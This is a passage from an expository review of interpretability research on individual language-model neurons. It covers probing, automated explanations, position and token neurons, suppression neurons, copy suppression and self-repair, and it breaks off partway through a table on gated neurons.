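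The evidence that the first quarter of the layers uses more superposition than the rest is less direct. Neurons in these layers have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealized model of superposition predicts. But universal neurons and the monosemantic neurons in the toy networks also tend to have strongly negative biases, so these weights and biases alone are not enough to distinguish superposition from single-concept neurons.

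Poor performance by a single-neuron probe doesn't prove that a concept is in superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. No single neuron would predict the whole description well, although each could be monosemantic. Larger models may also replace one broad neuron with several narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A single-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the large model, even though that model's neurons are more specific.

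A neuron can score well on a probing dataset without tracking the concept it was tested for. One neuron for the titles of scientific papers reached an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations by raw count. The rest were section headings, so the neuron probably tracks headings in general. Another neuron that seemed to identify ice hockey players actually responded to words connected with Canada.

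### Automated explanations

Probing requires a researcher to guess the concept in advance. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 propose a concept for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, producing the explanations mentioned in the first section. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone. The researchers scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

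Few explanations scored well. A score of 0.8 means that the predictions account for 64 per cent of the variance. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that about 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700. Both counts are less than 0.6 per cent of all neurons.

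These figures don't measure how many neurons are monosemantic. A neuron may score low because it mixes several concepts, because GPT-4 missed its concept, or because GPT-4 predicted badly from a correct explanation. OpenAI acknowledges in its post of the same title that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than humans did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, even though the neurons had not changed.

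High scores are not reliable either. The score used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If 1 per cent of excerpts contain "2001", there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the five random ones do, so the false half of the explanation would usually not lower the score. A correlation score also barely falls when an explanation omits a rare feature, however many excerpts one uses. For either of the two near-duplicate neurons described above, an explanation that mentions only the common feature would score more than 0.99.

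Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They put words and phrases that fitted each neuron's explanation into sentences, and the neurons were active on 64 per cent of those words and phrases. They also searched a large corpus for strings on which each neuron was active, and only 50 per cent of those strings fitted the explanation. A neuron that supposedly detected days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The test counted any activation above zero as active, so some of the mismatches may be weak responses with little effect on the model.

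Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on the neurons for the concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", for example, the model should predict 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value it has for a different year should change the answer to match that year. They found little or no such effect. But a neuron could respond only to years and still fail this test, because other neurons may also represent the year. Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result when they ablated individual neurons for facts about people, and they mention redundancy as a possible reason.

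An intervention that changes the output can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that changing activations along a direction can alter the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, which it calls an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers reasonable explanations, and they attribute the observed cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The dispute concerns directions optimized to produce an effect. Intervening on a single neuron leaves much less room for such optimization, though setting the neuron to a value it never normally has could still cause misleading effects.

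Researchers still have no standard way to score an explanation, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons, still relies on the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeatedly resamples the test data and returns a set of possible concepts for each neuron that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Resampling accounts for chance variation within a dataset, but it cannot supply kinds of text that the dataset lacks, which was the problem with BERT.

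*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from a neuron's weights instead of its activations. Multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. If these numbers have high kurtosis, a few tokens stand out. The paper's method, ROTATE, searches for a rotated version of the weight vector that has higher kurtosis but stays close to the original. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Each search produces a "vocabulary channel", which may correspond to one of the neuron's concepts.

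The method was tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. A language model described each of a neuron's channels, then wrote some texts that matched the description and some that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Average pass rates ranged from 46 to 71 per cent across layers, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. Descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on its activations.

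This progress improves descriptions of neurons that track several concepts, but it does not update the 2023 count. A polysemantic neuron can pass the channel test for each of its concepts, because the test does not require the neuron to be inactive on everything else.

### Inputs and outputs

The French neuron is *input-defined*, meaning that it is described by the text that activates it. Other neurons are *output-defined*, meaning that they are most simply described by how they change the model's predictions. Some neurons can be described simply in both ways. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Their direct effect on the logits made most tokens beginning with a capital letter more likely and most lower-case tokens less likely. The lower-case exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also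 help to complete web addresses after a full stop.

It is less clear whether to call a neuron "monosemantic" if its effect is simple but the texts that activate it have nothing obvious in common. Having one effect is not enough, because every neuron has a single output vector, even the one that activates on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. The effect must also be simple. For example, the neuron might change the logits of a few related tokens and leave the others nearly unchanged.

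High kurtosis in a neuron's output weights across the vocabulary is a rough sign that it promotes one concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with "concept vectors", neurons that Hong and colleagues had identified as promoting one concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons in one model and 95 per cent in another. However, concept vectors stand out because of the tokens they promote, so one would expect some difference. Kurtosis also doesn't show what activates a neuron. A neuron that detects French could have low kurtosis if it mainly influences later layers, and one that promotes a few related tokens could have high kurtosis even if it activates in unrelated contexts.

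A neuron that is active in seemingly unrelated contexts may still track one concept. For example, a neuron might raise the logits of capitalized tokens and be active after full stops, line breaks and opening quotation marks. The texts may have no subject in common, but in all of them the next word probably begins with a capital letter. Since a feature can be a property of the computation, this neuron could be monosemantic if it tracks the probability the model assigns to capitalized tokens. To test this, one could ablate the neuron, measure the total probability of those tokens, and check whether the neuron's normal activation rises and falls with it. If the activation follows no such property, the neuron has one role in the output but does not track one concept.

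In a gated MLP, the sign of a neuron's activation also matters, because the neuron can promote a set of tokens when its activation is positive and suppress them when it is negative. Calling such a neuron monosemantic requires explaining both the inputs that make it positive and those that make it negative, even though its output weights are the same in both cases.

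## Position neurons and token-detecting neurons

Language models have both position neurons and neurons that detect single tokens. The toy models suggested that features active on most tokens, such as position, should get their own neurons, but single-token neurons are harder to explain with those models.

### Measuring dependence on position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for position neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so every neuron is either exactly zero or active. The researchers ran the models on texts of T = 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and recorded how often each neuron was active at each position. If f_t is a neuron's activation frequency at position t and f is its average over all positions, the *mutual information*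 between activity and position is

I = (1/T) Σ_t [ f_t log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

*I* is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position. It reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, if the neuron is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if *I* was above 0.05.

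The count includes some neurons that depend mostly on the text and misses some that depend only on position. For example, a neuron active on 70 per cent of tokens in the first half of each text and 30 per cent in the second scores 0.08 and passes, although position removes only 12 per cent of the uncertainty about its activity. A neuron active on only the first ten tokens of every text scores 0.03 and fails, although position determines its activity completely.

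The clearest position neurons show the same pattern in all three kinds of text. Some are always active before a certain position and never after it, or the reverse. *Oscillatory* neurons alternate between active and inactive ranges of positions. Others are never active in some ranges, and elsewhere their activity depends on the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten strongly oscillatory neurons have similar patterns shifted along the text, which together cover all positions, and none of the ten is redundant.

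Oscillatory neurons were the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach only one extreme also replaced the two-sided switches. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on exact position, even though all of them have position embeddings. However, they measured one neuron at a time, so they could have missed position information that a large model spreads over many neurons, each depending on position too weakly to pass the cutoff. The presence of oscillatory neurons also varied with the amount of training. When the researchers trained their own 125-million-parameter model, these neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 batches and present after 300,000.

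Gurnee and colleagues applied the same measure to their GPT-2 replications and found a similar variety of patterns, mostly in the first three layers. Some of these neurons had close counterparts in models trained with other seeds, so those neurons are not specific to one training run. In OPT, position neurons appear in the first third of the layers and, with weaker patterns, in the rest. Voita and colleagues conjecture that the model first uses position to detect short patterns and later to handle longer contexts.

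### What position neurons add to position embeddings

GPT-2 and OPT already store a learned vector p_t for each position and add it to the token's embedding. A neuron whose activation a(t) depends only on position adds a(t) w_out to the residual stream. The model could have stored p_t + a(t) w_out in the position embedding table instead, without using a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues remark on the puzzle of why these neurons exist. A table with a separate vector for each position can hold any function of position, including a sudden jump, so the neurons' thresholds do not explain them.

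The timing may matter, because a vector in the embedding table affects the first attention layer and every later normalization, while a neuron's output appears only after its own layer. The neuron may also be easier to learn. A neuron that is active from position 200 to 300 receives a training signal from all the tokens in that range, while each vector in the table receives one only from tokens at its own position. Neither study tested these explanations or ablated the position neurons. One test would replace each neuron's activation with its average at that position. If the predictions stayed the same, the neuron would contribute only positional information.

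Models can also learn position neurons without position embeddings. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with no position encoding and found many strong position neurons, but no oscillatory ones. The model could infer position because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head gives every token the same attention score, the first token receives a weight of 1/t at position t. A neuron that activates when this weight exceeds 0.01 would be active only before position 100. Later positions are much harder to tell apart, since the weight changes by only about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. This may be why the model had no oscillatory neurons.

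### Position in models with rotary encoding

Rotary encoding leaves the token's own vector unchanged, as *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) points out, so the residual stream starts without positional information. A neuron that represents position would therefore not duplicate information already in the embedding.

Such models can still obtain absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) separates the positional information available to attention heads into a part from the causal mask, which hides later tokens, and a part carried by the residual stream. Without the mask, every token can attend to the same number of tokens, so the paper attributes any remaining positional information to the stream. The separation is approximate because removing the mask also changes activations throughout the network.

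Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found positional features in Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary encoding. They took sparse-autoencoder features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens and correlated the stream's component along each feature's direction with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. Directions that tracked position in the whole text occurred throughout the model, while those that tracked position in a paragraph or sentence occurred mostly before layer 10. The paragraph features did not respond to artificial line breaks, so they seem to follow the paragraphs themselves.

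These features are directions in the residual stream, so they show that the model represents position but not that it has position neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also studied Pythia-160M, which applies rotary encoding to a quarter of the coordinates in each head, but the position neurons they present are from GPT-2. It is unclear how common position neurons are in rotary models.

### Neurons for tokens, letters and the previous token

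To identify what their universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token with 1 or 0, for example according to whether it contains a digit. If v is the neuron's activation, y is the label and β is the share of tokens labelled 1, the score is

1 − [ (1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1) ] / Var(v)

The score is the share of the activation's variance that the label explains. Suppose the label is "on" for 1 per cent of tokens, and a neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens and 0 on all others. If the variance within each group is 0.05, the total variance is about 0.30 and the score is 0.83. With a yes-or-no label, the score equals the squared correlation between label and activation, so a rare second concept hardly lowers it.

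The most common family was *unigram neurons*, which are active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers. *Alphabet neurons*, a special case, respond most strongly to a single letter as a token and less strongly to other tokens that begin with it. There are universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Sun and colleagues also found features for initial letters in Gemma 2 2B, but those raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens and are active on many tokens only near the end of the model.

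After finding the comma neuron described in the first section, Gurnee and colleagues shifted the labels by one token and reran the tests. This revealed many more *previous-token neurons*, mostly in layers 4 to 6. These neurons rely on attention heads for information about the preceding token.

Like position neurons, unigram neurons seem redundant, because the embedding table has a separate vector for every token and could already contain anything that depends only on the current token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings lack some of the necessary information and that the neurons create an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

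Unigram neurons can add information about a token's context. The token "an" can be a word by itself, begin a word, as in "anagram", or occur inside one, as in "Gigantism". Some unigram neurons respond differently to these uses, which a fixed vector for "an" cannot distinguish. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors to represent a token as input and to predict it as output. These two uses may require different information, and a neuron can add information that is useful only for representing the input. If this is an important reason for unigram neurons, models with separate input and output vectors should need fewer of them.

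### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues used stricter criteria. A *token detector* must respond to between one and five tokens, activate at least 95 per cent of the time each one occurs, and have those tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations. The 95 per cent activation rate measures sensitivity, while the last condition limits responses to other tokens, including weak ones, because any value above zero counts as active. However, the researchers excluded the start-of-text token, which accounts for most activations in many neurons.

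The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. Smaller models have fewer detectors. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens. These are mostly tokens that the layers below do not cover, so together the layers cover more than 10,000 tokens, around a fifth of the vocabulary.

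The same study found neurons that detect three-token sequences. Its criterion let each neuron detect up to 50 sequences, so a detector need not be specific to one phrase. The number of sequences with a detector rises sharply at 30 billion parameters.

### Removing the current token

The output weights of one neuron that detects "weather" promote "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and suppress "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues report that over 80 per cent of token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them, compared with about half expected by chance.

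This removal is useful because the stream at "weather" starts as the embedding of "weather" but must encode a prediction of the next token by the last layer. OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so whatever remains of the original vector tends to raise the score of "weather" as the next token. The evidence covers only the direction of the neurons' output. Ablating the detectors and testing how well a probe identifies the current token in later layers could measure how much information they remove.

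Newer models with gated MLPs may work differently. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 of them, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and the input weights of its linear branch. When the gate is positive, a neuron with a positive cosine tends to reinforce what that branch detects, and a neuron with a negative cosine tends to remove it. In all 12 models the median cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the early layers.

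Gerstner and Schütze therefore question whether the findings from OPT and GPT-2 apply to gated models. But a median over a whole layer cannot rule out a small group such as token detectors, which make up about one in 440 neurons even in the largest OPT model. A detector can also suppress its token without having opposed input and output weights, because its input weights need not resemble the token's row of the unembedding. To settle the question, researchers would have to search gated models for token detectors directly.

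### Dead neurons

In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were never active in over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues call these neurons *dead*. They occur in the first half of the network, where the token detectors are, and are more common in larger models. Some may respond to very rare inputs. If tokens were independent, a neuron that was never active in 20 million of them would be unlikely to activate on more than about 1.5 tokens in ten million.

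A layer can have dead neurons even when it needs more active ones, so dead neurons don't rule out the idea that superposition results from a shortage of neurons. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every training token receives no gradient from the loss, so training cannot easily revive it. The same problem stopped the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues from learning when all their biases started near −1.

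OPT's 350-million-parameter model has position neurons but no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to many more tokens than those in the other OPT models. Unlike those models, it normalizes the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that small design choices can strongly affect how interpretable neurons are, although one model is not enough evidence to establish the cause.

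### Frequency as an explanation

Position only roughly fits the prediction that features active on most tokens get their own neurons. It is split across several neurons, and the largest OPT models have fewer precise position neurons even though position is just as frequent a feature in them. A feature can also stay in the residual stream without occupying any neuron if the model does not need to apply a nonlinearity to it.

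Token neurons show that a feature can have its own neuron without being frequent. This is consistent with the prediction, which doesn't specify which rare features get one. But unigram neurons are the most common family of universal neurons, so frequency cannot be the main reason for single-concept neurons.

A neuron that responded to both "weather" and "title" would add the same output vector for both. One OPT detector for "title" promotes "holder", which would be a poor prediction after "weather". Other neurons could correct the error, but using a separate neuron for each token avoids it. The toy models might still lead one to expect tokens to share neurons, because two tokens never occupy the same position, so a shared neuron would never have to represent both at once.

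Voita and colleagues also suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns, which are few enough for some to have dedicated neurons, whereas the more abstract concepts of later layers are too numerous. The largest OPT model has over a million neurons in its first half and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough neurons for each token to have its own. Larger models also have more token detectors, which supports this explanation. But 50,000 tokens can form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. This agrees with the earlier finding that neurons for word combinations in Pythia respond to many unrelated combinations.

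### Near-duplicate neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found many groups of universal neurons whose members detect the same token. This duplication seems wasteful if neurons are valuable, and they considered five explanations for it.

*Weight decay* penalizes the squared lengths of the weight vectors, so two neurons can have a lower total penalty than one neuron that computes the same function. Suppose a neuron has input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 2, for a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. Two copies with the same input weights and half the output weights compute the same function for a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A single ReLU neuron can also reach a penalty of 4 by rescaling its input and output weights to equal lengths, so copying gives it no advantage. Rescaling a GELU neuron this way changes its function, so copying could still lower the penalty in GPT-2, which uses GELU. But if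 weight decay caused the duplication, the duplicates should have nearly identical weights, and few of them do.

Dropout can make redundancy useful, but in these GPT-2 models it acts on the MLP's output, after the neurons' contributions are summed, so duplicating a neuron gives little protection.

The duplicates could also be leftovers that were useful early in training and never disappeared. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons in five copies of GPT-2 small at a quarter, half and three quarters of training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 to 5.7 per cent, and over 80 per cent of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. As a group, they are not useless leftovers, because setting all of them to zero substantially changed the model's predictions, especially in the first layer, where many unigram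 neurons are.

Individual duplicates could still be leftovers, since the ablations removed whole groups at once and leftovers would also be expected to persist. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95 per cent of a model's neurons, had only a minimal effect. That would be remarkable and needs replication.

The remaining two explanations both allow duplicates to have different weights. Under *hidden polysemanticity*, each neuron also responds to rare features of its own, like the three "social security" neurons in the previous section. Under *ensembling*, the neurons' errors partly cancel. If four neurons have independent errors of equal size, their average has half the typical error of one. Gurnee and colleagues support this mainly with groups of late-layer neurons that affect the same set of output tokens. Ensembling could also help detect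 the current token, though the need is less obvious because the model receives that token exactly. GPT-2 medium has about 50,000 token embeddings in 1,024 dimensions, so a neuron that detects one token also picks up interference from others, and neurons with different input weights pick up different interference.

The two explanations can therefore describe the same neurons. The "social security" neurons fit both, because adding them together makes their other responses matter less. Collecting the tokens on which two duplicate neurons disagree could show which explanation fits them better. If the cause is hidden polysemanticity, these tokens should fall into recognizable groups, such as particular phrases, while independent errors should be small and spread over unrelated text.

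## Suppression neurons

Unlike position and token neurons, neurons in the last layers are often easier to describe by their effect on the model's predictions than by the text that activates them. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium affect the vocabulary in a recognizable pattern, such as raising or lowering the scores of one group of tokens. They compare these neurons to motor neurons, which trigger an action.

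### Reading a neuron from its output weights

A neuron with activation n adds n w_out to the residual stream. If we ignore the layers that come later, and the final normalization divides the stream by s, this changes the logits by

(n / s) W_U w_out

The vector W_U w_out can be computed from the weights alone and has one entry for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). A positive activation raises the logits of tokens with positive entries and lowers those of tokens with negative entries.

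Nobody can read 50,257 numbers for each of 98,304 neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues looked at the shape of their distribution. Besides variance and kurtosis, they used *skew*, the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is positive if the longer tail is on the high side and negative if it is on the low side. Three idealized neurons show how these numbers separate the cases:

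| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises 1 per cent of tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| lowers 1 per cent of tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| raises half of all tokens by 1 and lowers the rest by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first is a *prediction neuron*, the second is a *suppression neuron*, and the third is a *partition neuron*. Real neurons also have small effects on all other tokens, so their numbers are less extreme.

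One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. The model also has a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of the same numbers, and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of tokens that do not. Since GPT-2's tokens include the space before a word, this neuron helps determine whether the next token starts a new word or continues the current one.

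Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so raising the logits of 1 per cent of tokens by 1 has the same effect as lowering the other 99 per cent by 1. The skew of a neuron's effects on the logits shows whether it is shorter to describe the neuron as raising some tokens or as lowering the others.

High kurtosis is also evidence that the model uses its neuron axes. A random direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons gives each neuron a weight of about 1/64, so it would have only 1/64 of the year neuron's effect on years, mixed with the effects of thousands of other neurons. Its distribution would usually have a much lighter tail.

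### Prediction first, suppression last

Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium with different random seeds. They replaced the products with cosine similarities so that the lengths of the vectors did not matter. Prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them in the last layers. The pattern was almost the same in all five copies.

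GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have caused the pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate matrices, and got largely the same result.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found this order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 per cent of the way through the layers. In the Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15 per cent of a layer and suppression neurons 25 per cent, at least three times the density in the other two families.

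The *logit lens* shows what a model would predict at a given depth by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. These intermediate predictions began to approach the final one quickly around the depth where prediction neurons became common. This suggests that prediction neurons contribute to the change, but other components also change with depth. In Pythia, the intermediate predictions sometimes kept approaching the final one, even at an increasing rate, after prediction neurons had become less common.

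Lad and colleagues propose that suppression neurons dominate a final stage of processing, in which the model removes obsolete features and adjusts the confidence of its prediction. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the intermediate predictions rises in the last layers, meaning the predictions become less certain. Suppression neurons can cause this by lowering the probability of the most likely token, but they can also make a prediction more certain by lowering the probabilities of competing tokens.

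### Why suppress the token that comes next?

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are far more often active when the next token actually belongs to the group they suppress, such as years, than when it does not. They suggest that these neurons respond when a token from that group is plausible but not certain.

Suppose a year follows "The treaty was signed in" in 88 per cent of similar texts. We can treat all years as one option and all other tokens as the other, and let the two start with equal logits. A prediction neuron adds 3 to the logit for years, which raises their probability from 50 to 95 per cent. A suppression neuron then subtracts 1, which lowers it to 88 per cent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option that occurs:

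| Next token | Loss with the prediction neuron only | Loss with both neurons |
|---|---|---|
| a year (88 per cent of cases) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| something else (12 per cent) | 3.05 | 2.13 |
| average | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The suppression neuron can be useful even though it is active mostly before years. When a year does follow, the neuron makes the prediction slightly worse. It still lowers the average loss, because without it the model is overconfident that a year will follow and incurs a large loss in the rare cases when it is wrong. Where a year has almost no chance of coming next, subtracting 1 from its logit would change the prediction very little, so activating the neuron there would have almost no benefit.

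The neuron in this example improves the model's *calibration*, the agreement between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. But a single prediction neuron that added 2 instead of 3 would do equally well, so calibration alone does not explain why the model has both kinds of neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues found groups of prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens and suggest that they work as an ensemble, like the duplicate neurons in the previous section. Suppression neurons in the last layers may also have an advantage over earlier prediction neurons, because they receive the sum of the earlier contributions and can respond when it is too large. These explanations are based on the neurons' weights and activations. Ablating the suppression neurons for years would test them directly by showing whether the model becomes overconfident about years in particular.

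Lad and colleagues looked for ensembles in GPT-2 XL by training linear probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". They trained the probes on 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons, separately and in groups. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. This fits the finding that suppression neurons are active when the token they suppress is likely. Every group probe was more accurate than any single-neuron probe, and probes on groups of prediction neurons could be more accurate than the model.

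The comparison with the model is not quite fair, because the probes only distinguished between two equally common classes, while the model predicted one of 50,257 tokens. Groups of neurons would also do better than single neurons if each neuron responded to a different kind of context before "ing". The experiment therefore shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but not that they estimate the same thing with independent errors.

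### Copy suppression in attention heads

Attention heads can suppress likely tokens too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, a head in the second-to-last attention layer of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

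The head's weights show both steps. The researchers calculated how strongly the head would attend to each token if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the strongest attention went to the predicted token itself. They then calculated how attending to each token would change the logits. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

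To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. This changed the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as much as replacing the head's entire direct effect with its average did. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of what the head does on ordinary web text.

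The researchers do not know why such heads develop. The heads may reduce overconfidence, as suppression neurons may do. L10H7 raises the entropy of the model's predictions, while most heads lower it. The evidence on calibration is harder to interpret, because McDougall and colleagues report that L10H7 reduces overconfidence but also that removing its direct effect makes the model underconfident, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

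Alternatively, the heads may correct earlier heads that copy too readily. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) supports this explanation with models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The paper identified the head in each trained model that most helped it choose the correct name over one repeated in the text. All three heads attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit. Tracing these heads back through training showed that suppression developed later than copying. This order would be expected if suppression were a response to copying, but the order alone does not establish the cause.

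Attention heads and MLPs can also suppress tokens together. When a model lists several correct answers to a factual question, it has to avoid repeating any of them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that MLPs raise the logits of all the answers from the middle layers onwards, including those already given. In later layers, attention and MLPs both lower the logits of the answers already given. An MLP receives input only from its own position, so it probably relies on attention for information about which answers these are.

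### Self-repair after ablation

Suppression complicates ablation experiments. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. An observer might conclude that the first component has a small effect, or that the model has a backup for it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation when they ablated whole attention layers, and found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

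McDougall and colleagues measured how much copy suppression contributes to this *self-repair* in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, and L10H7 and another head partly suppress it. When the researchers ablated the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads suppressed "John" less, which accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. Other heads that had done little before began to copy "John".

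In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the analysis to ordinary text and individual neurons. They replaced an attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If the replacement lowers the direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

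Compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In one Llama model with 7 billion parameters, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the examined layer made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most typically had a negative effect on the correct token that became weaker after the ablation, as in the example with 1 and −0.7.

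Different neurons compensated in different texts. No neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined in Pythia-160M. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these could be suppression neurons. That would explain the variation, because each suppression neuron suppresses its own group of tokens.

Some self-repair does not involve neurons or heads at all. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the remaining contributions. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the correct token's logit changes by

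(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The normalization has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5, although its divisor changed by only 2 per cent. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalization offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. This makes it unlikely that all self-repair is a mechanism the model learned for that purpose.

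### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP, skew alone cannot separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Reversing the signs of a SwiGLU neuron's linear input weights and output weights leaves the model unchanged but reverses the skew of the neuron's logit effects, so the same neuron would move from one class to the other. Its kurtosis stays the same. To tell whether a neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens, one must also know the sign of its activation, which can vary between texts. In the open model OLMo-7B, one neuron predicts "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive.

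Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing what they read with what they write. Such a neuron has three weight vectors, which here are w_gate for the gate, w_up for the linear branch and w_out for the output. The classification uses the cosine similarity of w_out with each of the other two and treats values between −0.5 and 0.5 as close to zero:

| Direction of w_up relative to w_out | w_gate lies along the same line as w_out | w_gate does not |
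|---|---|---|
| similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| roughly orthogonal | proportional change | orthogonal output |

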